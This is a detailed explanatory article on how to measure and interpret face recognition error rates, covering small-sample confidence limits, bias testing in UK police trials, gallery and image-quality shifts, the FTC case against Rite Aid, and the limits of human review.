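By the rule of three, testers who see no errors in 300 searches can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 1% (3/300). This means that a system with a higher rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests, not that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or complications. A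 surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations could still have a death rate of 3%.

*Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015) gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which differs noticeably from 3/n only in tests of fewer than about 30 trials. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.9.

Supporting a claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10 million therefore takes 30 million independent searches without an error, or 69 million for 99.9% confidence. A single false match would raise the 30 million to about 47 million. To have a good chance of passing, a system also needs a true error rate well below the claimed one. A system with a true rate of 1 in 100 million would have about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 30 million searches.

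At their 2026 pace, the Metropolitan Police's cameras would need about five years to scan that many faces, and the count would have to restart if the software changed in that time. Essex Police resumed live face recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* cites a company announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. By the rule of three, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as 1 in 118,000, more than twice the rate of about 1 in 300,000 that London's police recorded in 2024–25.

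### Measuring a rate instead of limiting it

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the error rate. To measure the rate itself, testers need to observe some errors. Under the rule of 30, they need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. George Doddington and colleagues proposed this rule in the journal *Speech Communication* in 2000, and Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002) recommends it.

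The rule follows from how much counts vary by chance. A count of *k* independent errors has a standard deviation of about √k, and about 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. For 30 errors, that margin is 1.645 × √30, or about 9 errors, which is 30% of the count.

| False positive rate | Error-free searches needed to support it | Searches needed to measure it within 30% |
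|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, the College of Policing's limit | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 300,000, London streets in 2024–25 | 900,000 | 9 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |

London's figure comes from ten false alerts, so it could easily be wrong by half.

### Why 3,914 searches count for fewer

At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec algorithm gave no false matches in the National Physical Laboratory's 3,914 non-mated searches. By the rule of three, the true FPIR could be up to 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300. The Police National Database is about 100 times as large as the test gallery. If false matches rise in proportion to gallery size, the FPIR in use could be as high as about 8%.

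Even this assumes that the searches were independent, but they used photographs of only 401 people, about ten of each person. Someone who resembles a stranger in the gallery will probably resemble that stranger in several photographs. Mansfield and Wayman therefore warn that ten samples from each of 100 people provide less certainty than one sample from each of 1,000, and that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts.

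This effect was strong in the National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's live software. The laboratory's rates for each group imply that one black woman caused five of the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, in about ten walks past the cameras. Without her, the measured false positive rate would have been less than a third as high.

The most cautious approach is to count each person once, as if all ten photographs were copies of one. The upper limit for the Cognitec test then rises to 3 ÷ 401, or about 0.7%, and the limit for the 60 black women is 5%. This is too cautious, because photographs of the same person differ in lighting, pose and expression, and one may cause a false match when another doesn't.

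The laboratory's results at a threshold of 0.80 allow an estimate between these extremes. The National Physical Laboratory reports an FPIR of 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, calculated from the differences between people. For *n* independent searches, the standard error would be √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so this result is about as precise as one from 1,050 independent searches. For black women, with a rate of 9.9% and a standard error of 2.6 points, the equivalent is about 130. If the searches were as dependent at 0.90 as at 0.80, the limits are:

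| How the searches count | Highest plausible FPIR, everyone | Highest plausible FPIR, black women |
|---|---|---|
| Every search is independent | 0.08% | about 0.5% |
| Dependence estimated from the results at 0.80 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Each person counts once | 0.7% | 5% |

### When "not significant" becomes "equitable"

The small number of people in each group matters even more when the National Physical Laboratory judges whether a system treats groups equally. In the Cognitec report, the laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, that means chance alone would produce differences at least as large more than 5% of the time. But a difference may not be significant either because it is small or because the test included too few people, so almost every system would count as equitable in a test of only ten people.

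A power calculation gives the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. The volunteers included 60 black women and 168 white people. Suppose that white people never cause a false match, and count each person once. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small groups, then finds a significant difference only if at least three of the black women cause one. (With two, the p-value is 0.07.)

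| Black women who would cause a false match in the test | Chance of finding a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 58% |
| 7% | 80% |
| 10% | 95% |

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This comparison reaches it only if 7% of black women would cause a false match and no white people would. If the figure for black women were 2%, the test would miss the difference 88% of the time.

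The National Physical Laboratory used different significance tests, based on each person's own error rate, but they had the same weakness. In the Corsight test, the differences between groups were significant at a threshold of 50 but not at 55, where the p-value for the six groups was 0.47. Yet the relative gap barely changed, with black women's FPIR 5.1 times the overall rate at 50 and 4.9 times at 55. The gap was harder to detect at 55 because there were fewer false alerts. The laboratory acknowledged that the number of false alerts was "too low to reveal demographic variation", but still called the software equitable at that setting. Raising the threshold gave black women fewer false alerts, but it didn't make error rates equal across the groups.

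Pete Fussey, the former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, made a similar criticism of an earlier test. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested the NEC software used in London and South Wales, and the Metropolitan Police said there was no significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. In Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, Fussey objects that the force's "decisive conclusions" rest on just seven false matches. The laboratory used a watchlist of 178,000 images, about 20 times the usual length, which produces more false alerts to study but doesn't add any volunteers.

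The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, welcomed the 2023 study and accepted that variation at 0.6 or above was "statistically insignificant", but called for more work on fairness and accountability. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) went further and reported "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective searches. That may be true of the 401 volunteers, but it is too strong a claim about everyone the police search for.

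Essex Police, which use Corsight's software, had to reconcile two studies. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) describes one of them, a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past the force's cameras. The software was significantly more likely to identify black people on the watchlist correctly. Four of the six people it misidentified were black, compared with one in four participants. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If everyone were equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be black about 4% of the time.

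Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". The Cambridge result is such evidence, although it is weak. The force kept its threshold at 55, partly because the National Physical Laboratory had called that setting equitable.

Under a better criterion, the agency would first choose the highest false positive rate it could accept for any group, then approve the system only if the upper limit on the rate for the worst-affected group was below that rate. A small test would then make a system harder to approve instead of easier.

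In the Corsight test at a threshold of 55, the measured rate for black women was 0.83%, and a rough upper limit, two standard errors higher, is 2.5%. If the limit scales in proportion to the length of the watchlist, it is 0.25% for 18,000 images and 0.025% for 1,800. The software would then meet the College of Policing's standard of 0.1% with the shorter list but not the longer one. Essex's recent watchlists held about 2,000 people, so comparing the upper limit with the standard would support the force's choice of threshold better than the absence of a significant difference does.

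### Getting more from a limited sample

Comparing every volunteer with every other one produces the most comparisons from a given number of people. About 7,750 people make 30 million pairs, while 30 million pairs with nobody in common would take 60 million people. Mansfield and Wayman recommend this method because it uses the data efficiently and doesn't bias the estimate, although the comparisons aren't independent.

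A large test can miss a problem when a few unusual faces cause most of the errors. If the software matches one person in 10,000 with many strangers, a sample of 7,750 people has a 46% chance of including nobody like that. Comparing every pair of people in such a sample would take 30 million comparisons and still not reveal the problem. A large gallery can also make a test look bigger than it is. The Cognitec test involved about 700 million comparisons, but only 401 people appeared in the probes.

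Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate error rates too low to observe. It deals with the highest values in a sample, and it predicts that scores above a sufficiently high level often follow a simple curve. Among the scores that pass that level, the share that exceed it by more than *y* points is roughly:

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the share falls, and ξ sets how often extremely high scores occur. Testers estimate both from the scores they have and then extend the curve. If ξ is close to zero, the share halves each time the score rises by a fixed amount. Corsight's false positive rate roughly halves with every 3.5-point increase.

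Extending that pattern from the measured rate of 1.2% at a threshold of 45 gives about 1 in 85,000 at a threshold of 80. But the 48 false alerts at 45 came from only 27 people, and the rate could also plausibly halve every 3 points, which would give 1 in 270,000, or every 4.5 points, which would give 1 in 18,000. The estimate also assumes that no new kind of error appears at higher scores. In 2002, Mansfield and Wayman opposed ever replacing measured scores with a model. That seems too strict for a rough estimate, but sensible for evidence used to justify an irreversible action.

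Software can also generate millions of artificial faces. Mansfield and Wayman rejected these too, partly because such faces would favour algorithms that represent faces much as the generator does. Generators have improved greatly since then, but a test still has to establish how often the algorithm wrongly matches two real strangers. A generator can only reproduce the resemblances that its developers' data and methods give it, so its faces are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that errors are rare.

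Agencies can test a system on large numbers of real photographs or videos without stopping anyone. The recordings in the Corsight test also showed about 132,000 members of the public, more than 300 times the number of volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory discarded the alerts these people set off because it had no data identifying them. A tester who doesn't know who a passer-by is can't be sure whether a strong match is a lookalike or the person on the watchlist.

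### Twins and wrong labels

Even when testers have names for everyone, some of the names will be wrong. If the true false match rate is 1 in 10 million, a test that finds every false match in 30 million non-mated searches will find about three. But if one in 100,000 of those searches is for someone who is in the gallery under another name, the system may correctly find about 300 of these people, and the testers will count them as errors. About 99% of the apparent false matches would then come from mistakes in the test's records.

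Testers have to investigate the highest scores to find such mistakes, but doing so can tempt them to explain errors away. Mansfield and Wayman advise excluding data only for reasons that are fixed in advance and don't depend on the score. In the Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory marked the position of the eyes by hand for 28 photographs with odd results, including some in which a face in the background had caused a false recognition. This was reasonable because operators can do the same in real searches, but the published error rates apply only if they do.

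Identical twins can produce false matches even when the labels are correct. The 401 volunteers included one pair, and comparisons between the twins scored as high as comparisons between two photographs of the same person. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its results for non-mated searches. Mansfield and Wayman recommend this exclusion when measuring false match rates.

Leaving twins out of a test makes sense for comparing algorithms, but not for deciding whether to jail someone. Suppose one person in 150 has an identical twin, roughly the real rate, and a gallery holds one person in 1,000. About one search in 150,000 would then be for someone whose twin is in the gallery. If the software can't tell twins apart, these searches alone would raise the false positive rate to about 67 times 1 in 10 million. A larger test wouldn't reveal this if it also left twins out.

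### Counting the people the cameras miss

False alerts in the street at least leave a record. Essex Police's website lists 16 deployments with about 281,000 faces in total, 145 correct alerts and no incorrect ones, although one entry records an "incorrect intervention". The force attributes four false alerts in earlier deployments to poor-quality images, "rather than failures of the live matching process". This distinction may help the supplier fix the software, but the passer-by is wrongly flagged in either case.

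As in London, there is no count of misses. Testers can get one by putting volunteers' photographs on the watchlist and sending the volunteers past the cameras. Because the testers know who walked past and when, they can count the alerts that should have happened.

Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that, at a threshold of 55, the hit rate was 89% in the National Physical Laboratory's test and 50.7% in the Cambridge study. The cameras missed about 18 people on the watchlist across the 16 Essex deployments if the first rate applied there, and about 141 if the second did.

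With 188 actors, the sampling error is only a few percentage points, which can't explain a gap of 38 points. Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, argue that a test measures everything involved in it, including the equipment, the surroundings and how the participants behave. The laboratory's volunteers walked past the cameras on sunny days and were told not to look down at their phones. Recruiting thousands more volunteers would have measured the hit rate under those conditions more precisely, but it would not have shown how many wanted people the cameras miss on an ordinary day in Essex.

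## When the people and images in use differ from those in the test

The Essex cameras are a case of population shift, which means any difference between the people, images or base rate in a test and those in use. Four kinds matter most in face recognition, and each changes a different rate:

| What differs | In the test | In use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% of people searched for are enrolled | 1% are enrolled | Precision falls from 97% to 27% |
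| Demographic mix | 80% white, 10% Asian, 10% black | 40% white, 20% Asian, 40% black | Average FPIR rises from 1.0% to 3.0% |
| Image quality | Good photographs | Blurred photographs | Hit rate falls from 99.8% to 33%, and FPIR from 0.2% to almost zero |
| Gallery | 180,000 images | 19 million images | FPIR rises from 0.08% to about 8% |

The first two rows use the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec algorithm at a threshold of 0.80. Nearly half of the laboratory's searches were for enrolled people, which raises the precision. If only one search in 100 is for an enrolled person, the hit rate and FPIR stay the same, but most matches are wrong. The second row uses two invented mixes of people. Each group's FPIR stays the same, but the average triples because more of the searches are for people from groups with high rates.

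The last row assumes independent comparisons, as in the formula for large databases, and starts from the highest rate that the clean result at 0.90 allows. It also treats the police database as 100 copies of the test gallery, which had 60,000 images each of white, Asian and black people. If the database were instead 80% white, 10% Asian and 10% black, and false matches happened only within these groups, the FPIR at a threshold of 0.80 would rise from 0.04% to about 10% for white people, from 4.0% to 73% for Asian people and from 5.5% to 83% for black people. The rate for white people increases by the largest factor because the database has about 250 times as many white faces as the test gallery, but about 30 times as many from each of the other groups.

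In *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) compared predictions of this kind with measured results. They showed that an algorithm that treats groups equally in one-to-one matching can still treat them unequally in searches.

Amazon used a similar argument to defend its Rekognition software, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. The American Civil Liberties Union had reported that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people, and that a disproportionate number of them were people of colour. Amazon replied that the mix of faces in the mugshot gallery might explain the imbalance. It also objected that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, when its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Both points could be true, but a police force that kept the default threshold would have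 had the same problem with false matches.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that, as galleries grow, the best-scoring strangers score higher while true matches score about the same. With a fixed threshold, this leads to more false matches but not many more misses. Without a threshold, more strangers rank above the right person. In one of the reviewed studies, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, accuracy fell by about the same amount each time the gallery doubled in size.

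### What poor images do to the error rates

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) suggests that some wrongful arrests happened partly because police expected security camera images to work as well as mugshots. Researchers have tested the difference by degrading good photographs in controlled ways.

Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, used about 127,000 mugshots of 26,400 black and white Americans. Each person's newest photograph was the probe, and the older ones went into the gallery. They blurred the probes in five steps, or shrank them from 224 by 224 pixels to as little as 28 by 28, and searched the gallery with three open-source algorithms.

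They then counted how often another person outranked the right one. They call this the FPIR, but it covers only enrolled people and involves no threshold. With the ArcFace algorithm, the rate for both black and white women rose above 1% under the strongest blur and above 10% at 28 by 28 pixels. The rate differed much more between men and women than between black and white people. Even AdaFace, which was designed for poor-quality images, showed the same pattern.

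This happened because blurring and shrinking lowered the scores of true matches but hardly changed those of strangers, so the right person's score fell below that of the best lookalike. With a fixed threshold, the same change would mainly have caused misses.

Pangelinan and colleagues found this when they compared their consensus test with thresholds. With a threshold of 0.495, set on good photographs, the system found only 33% of enrolled people when the probes were moderately blurred, and it accepted almost no strangers. Lowering the threshold to 0.368 to suit the blurred images raised the share of enrolled people found to 91%, but the system then also accepted 9% of strangers. The likelihood ratio of a match was then about 10, compared with about 500 for good photographs, because the blur had destroyed information that a lower threshold could not restore.

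In a third experiment, reported in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 synthetic faces and drew samples from them 256 times. Each time, they searched for 167 faces in a gallery of 167, which contained about half of the people searched for. They varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution of the probe images, and kept the threshold that the software's developers recommend.

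Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were generally most common when images were close to their original quality and fell as the images degraded, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. Black women had the worst results overall. As the images got worse, the gaps between groups narrowed for false positives and widened for misses.

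In the discussion section of the same paper, Cuellar and colleagues write that both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts these results. They also argue that face recognition remains much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions, comparing a false positive rate of 0.0001% for faces with 0.1% for fingerprint examiners. But the first figure is for a single comparison of good photographs. At that rate, a search of 19 million images for someone who isn't among them would produce about 19 false matches. A gallery of 167 faces is too small to show how the software would perform at that scale.

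Together, the experiments suggest that searching with a poor probe image and a strict threshold mostly produces misses. The risk of a false arrest grows when investigators respond to those misses by lowering or removing the threshold, because a stranger is then more likely to be returned as the top match.

Pangelinan, King and Bowyer (2026), in *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality*, report lower accuracy and wider demographic gaps when the gallery image is poor as well as the probe image. Pangelinan and colleagues cite this work among studies in which false positive identification rates exceeded 20%.

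The experiments on blur, resolution and lighting degraded each probe image in only one way. A face in security footage may be blurred, badly lit, turned away and half covered all at once, and UK inspectors have found police forces searching with unsuitable images. Cuellar and colleagues mention an officer who pasted facial features from sharp photographs onto a poor image of a suspect before searching, and the error rates from these experiments don't apply to a probe like that.

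### Are benchmark photographs too good?

Critics writing in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argue that the photographs in benchmarks are too good to show how face recognition performs in police work. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument, noting that the algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one enrolled person in 500, but about one in 30 when kiosk images were searched against a gallery of visa photographs. Kiosk images are still much better than most security footage. Nobody has a large collection of very difficult images with reliable names attached, so how much higher the error rate would go is unknown.

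NIST replies that false positives differ greatly between groups even when the images are good. The probes in its test of searches were portraits that staff took with a dedicated camera, with good exposure, a uniform pose and no glasses. The 200-fold gap between East Asian and East European women came from this test.

Both sides can be right, because the critics are mainly concerned with the number of errors, while NIST's reply is about how error rates differ between groups. Tests on good photographs can show that an algorithm has trouble telling some people apart, but a low error rate on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on a blurred still. NIST warns that the false positive rates in its table don't apply to other galleries, and recommends the table for comparing algorithms on the gallery used in the test.

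Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice false match rates differ between racial groups by a factor of only about 1.5, much less than NIST found. NIST's larger ratios could partly reflect wrong labels or different cameras in different countries. But Klare gave this figure in a private communication without published data, and the UK tests, which used photographs of people living in one country, also found a very large gap for one algorithm. A buyer should measure the gap in its own system instead of assuming either figure.

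### Rite Aid

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live face recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. The FTC's complaint alleges that Rite Aid never tested the technology's accuracy, either before launching it or during a pilot in a few stores. Rite Aid asked neither of its two suppliers for test results. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

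Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the images came from security cameras and staff phones, and some were photographs of video screens. The company generally kept the images indefinitely. An employee told the supplier that most images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night.

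The watchlist included people from distant cities, although someone caught stealing in Los Angeles is very unlikely to walk into a shop in New York. An alert for that person in New York has very low prior odds of being correct, but the software treated it like any other. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. A single enrolment caused more than 900 alerts across over 130 stores in five days. Staff acted on some of the alerts, for example by asking customers to leave.

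The stores with face recognition also served a different population from the chain as a whole. White people were the largest group in the areas surrounding about 80% of all Rite Aid stores, but only about 40% of the stores that used face recognition. Alerts in mainly black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores, and staff generally couldn't see the scores. In one case the system matched a black woman to an image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

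Other customers were followed, searched or accused of theft in front of their families, and some couldn't buy medicine they needed. Staff reported thousands of false alerts, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts in those months, so the total number of people wrongly flagged is unknown.

Under the settlement, the FTC barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. A federal judge entered the order in February 2024, according to an FTC document. Rite Aid said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores, Steve Alder reports in *The HIPAA Journal*. No court ruled on the facts. But more than 2,000 alerts placed the same person in distant cities within an impossibly or implausibly short time, so it is unlikely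 that most of them were right.

### Correcting for a different base rate

If only the base rate has changed, statisticians can correct for it without a new test. If they know the new rate, they multiply the odds that a match is right by the new prior odds and divide by the old prior odds. For example, a Cognitec match scoring between 0.85 and 0.90 is 96% likely to be right if half the people searched for are enrolled, but only about 3% likely if one in 1,000 are.

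Usually nobody knows the new base rate. Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker showed how to estimate it from unlabelled results in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). Their method needs calibrated probabilities and works as follows:

1. Start with the base rate in the test as a first guess.
2. Recalculate the probability that each person is a target, using the current guess as the prior.
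3. Take the average of these probabilities as the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose a system has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and that half the people in the test were targets. In use, it flags 180 people out of 1,000. The first round lowers the estimated base rate from 50% to 24%, the second to 16% and the third to 13%. The estimate eventually settles at 10%, the rate at which the system would be expected to flag 180 people.

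Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola reached the same kind of estimate more directly in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Their method uses only the system's decisions and the error rates from a test, so the probabilities don't have to be calibrated. When there are two possible decisions, it reduces to:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (hit rate − false positive rate)

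In the example, this is (18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), or 10%. With more than two categories, the same reasoning gives a set of equations to solve together.

The trouble starts when targets are rare. Take the earlier crowd of a million people, with 100 targets and a hit rate of 90%. The test put the false positive rate at 0.10%, but the true rate in the street may be slightly different:

| True false positive rate | Alarms | Estimated number of targets |
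|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 990 | −11 |
| 0.10% | 1,090 | 100 |
| 0.11% | 1,190 | 211 |

Nearly all the alarms are false, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two large numbers. An error of a tenth in the false positive rate can double the estimate or make it negative. Measuring that rate to within a tenth, with 90% confidence, would take about 270,000 independent non-mated searches. Even if the rate were known exactly, chance variation in the number of alarms could put the estimate anywhere from about 30 to 170. The method of Saerens and colleagues can't produce a negative estimate, but it has the same weakness, because tiny errors in the probabilities assigned to a million non-targets can add up to more than the 100 real targets.

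Both methods also assume that targets and non-targets produce the same range of scores as in the test. If blur cut the hit rate from 90% to 30%, the formula would estimate 33 targets instead of 100, and the result would not reveal the mistake. For the same reason, neither method could show whether the cameras in the British Transport Police trial missed people on the watchlist or no one on it walked past.

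### Monitoring a system in use

Since these corrections fail when targets are rare, an agency has to verify some people's identities itself. It can start by auditing a random sample of alerts to establish who each person really was. By the rule of three, if 300 audited alerts contain no mistakes, precision is probably at least 99%. Showing 99.9% would take 3,000 alerts without a mistake, slightly more alerts than the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced between January and mid-October 2026. The sample has to be random because staff who choose which outcomes to record may leave out the embarrassing ones.

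An operator can detect some failures without knowing anyone's identity. Rite Aid could have searched its own records for people who seemed to be in two distant cities on the same day, or for single images that set off hundreds of alerts. These checks are easy to run, but they find only gross errors.

Audits of alerts can't find the people the system missed. To measure how often it misses people, an agency can enrol volunteers and have them walk past the cameras, as testers do, but using its usual cameras on ordinary working days, including at night and in bad weather. With 300 volunteers and a true hit rate of 90%, the measured rate would probably be within about three or four percentage points of the true one.

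Seeded probes can also measure false positives in retrospective searches. The agency would use real security cameras to photograph volunteers who are not in the database, then search for them and make sure that nobody acts on the results. If the FPIR on the UK's database of 19 million images is really 8%, about 375 volunteers would produce 30 false matches, enough to measure the rate to within 30% of its true value. The study would be small for a system that police use about 25,000 times a month, and it would replace a calculation based on a much smaller gallery with a direct measurement.

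The agency can then recalibrate by using these local results to calculate the likelihood ratio for each range of scores on its own images. Bhatta and colleagues note that software can easily estimate a probe's blur and resolution, and suggest using these measurements to set minimum standards for searches. An agency could also set different thresholds for sharp and blurred probes. It should choose them by capping false positives, because the threshold that balanced false positives and false negatives for blurred images accepted 9% of strangers. The agency would need to repeat its measurements if it adopted new cameras or software, or if its gallery grew much larger.

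Monitoring protects people only if bad results lead to changes. The FTC's order requires Rite Aid to stop using any automated biometric surveillance system whose risks it can't control. An agency could adopt a similar rule before it starts using a system, and specify the error rate at which it will switch the system off. Rite Aid had plenty of warnings. One of its executives told the supplier that an image uploaded earlier the same day, with an instruction to contact the police, had already caused "dozens of false alerts".

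## What human reviewers add to a machine match

Many agencies that use face recognition promise that a person will check each match before anyone acts on it. Suppose the software gives a false match in 1% of searches for people who aren't in the database, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of random pairs of strangers as the same person. Because the reviewer's errors aren't independent of the software's, we can't multiply the two rates and conclude that a mistake gets through in only 0.1% of these searches.

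They usually aren't, because the reviewer doesn't see random pairs. The software picks out the strangers who most resemble the person in the probe, and people also find those strangers harder to tell apart. If the reviewer accepts 40% of these lookalikes, the combined rate is 0.4%, four times the first estimate:

combined false positive rate = software's FPIR × share of its false matches that the reviewer accepts

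The table shows the effect on 10,000 searches, 100 of them for enrolled people. The software has a hit rate of 90%, and the reviewer accepts 90% of true matches.

| Who checks | Right names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| A reviewer who accepts 10% of wrong names | 81 | about 10 | 89% |
| A reviewer who accepts 40% of wrong names | 81 | about 40 | 67% |

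The reviewer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 in the second row but only 2.25 in the third. An agency that tests its reviewers on random pairs will therefore overestimate how strongly their agreement supports a match.

### How well people match unfamiliar faces

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists like those that passport staff review in Australia. Cognitec software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces closest to an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger's photograph with an earlier one of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant wasn't there.

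| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% without catching any frauds. The specialists did better because they picked the wrong face less often, but they missed the applicant about as often as everyone else.

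The time limit and the age of the earlier photographs, which averaged nearly ten years for adults, made the test hard. But ageing can't explain the errors on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are easier to mistake for the applicant than those a human would find in a small one.

Better software may make the reviewer's job harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* summarises a 2024 experiment by Clothier and colleagues, in which lists from newer algorithms contained more convincing lookalikes. Reviewers found the right person less often and wrongly picked someone more often when that person was absent. In another experiment, reviewers made more false identifications with longer lists. The Michigan State Police list that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert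 Williams in Detroit had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

People do better with more time and only two photographs to compare. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave specialists three months to judge 20 difficult pairs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people. Examiners could use their usual tools. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect.

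| Group | Number tested | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with a natural talent for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

The four algorithms in the study scored between 0.68, for one from 2015, and 0.96, for the best from 2017. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used an academic algorithm that made no errors on 160 pairs of photographs. Thirty people who tried the same pairs in a pilot averaged 64% correct.

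People have not improved in the same way. In Towler, Dunn and colleagues' *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 76% on White and colleagues' test of candidate lists. That is the best group result on the test, but they still got about one list in four wrong.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Rite Aid's staff, for example, eventually noticed that the system had matched a black woman to an image of a white woman. A reviewer helps least with close lookalikes, because both the reviewer and the software may get them wrong. People and software judge similarity somewhat differently, so a human check has some value. Mueller and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, of about 0.5, between people's and the algorithm's similarity ratings for pairs of photographs of the same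 person. For pairs showing different people, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant, but the test had only 16 such pairs.

### When the reviewer knows the software's answer

A reviewer who would have spotted a false match on their own may accept it after learning that the software reported a match. This tendency to give a machine's answer too much weight is called automation bias.

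In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how labels affect people's judgments of whether two faces match. They asked 376 volunteers whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person, and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity photographs. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the labels came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

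| What volunteers were told | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Likelihood ratio of "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

The labels changed how much resemblance people required before answering "same", but didn't make them significantly worse at telling faces apart. In effect, a reviewer has a threshold, as a machine does, and a reported match lowers it. Labels attributed to a person had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces.

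Warning reviewers may not be enough. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found that wrong labels lowered accuracy. This happened even when the researchers told people to ignore the labels, according to a later paper, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The later study found that people rely on the software more when they are hurried, as an officer responding to a live alert usually is. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's answer had more influence when masks hid part of the face. Poor security footage may have a similar effect, because it also gives the reviewer less information.

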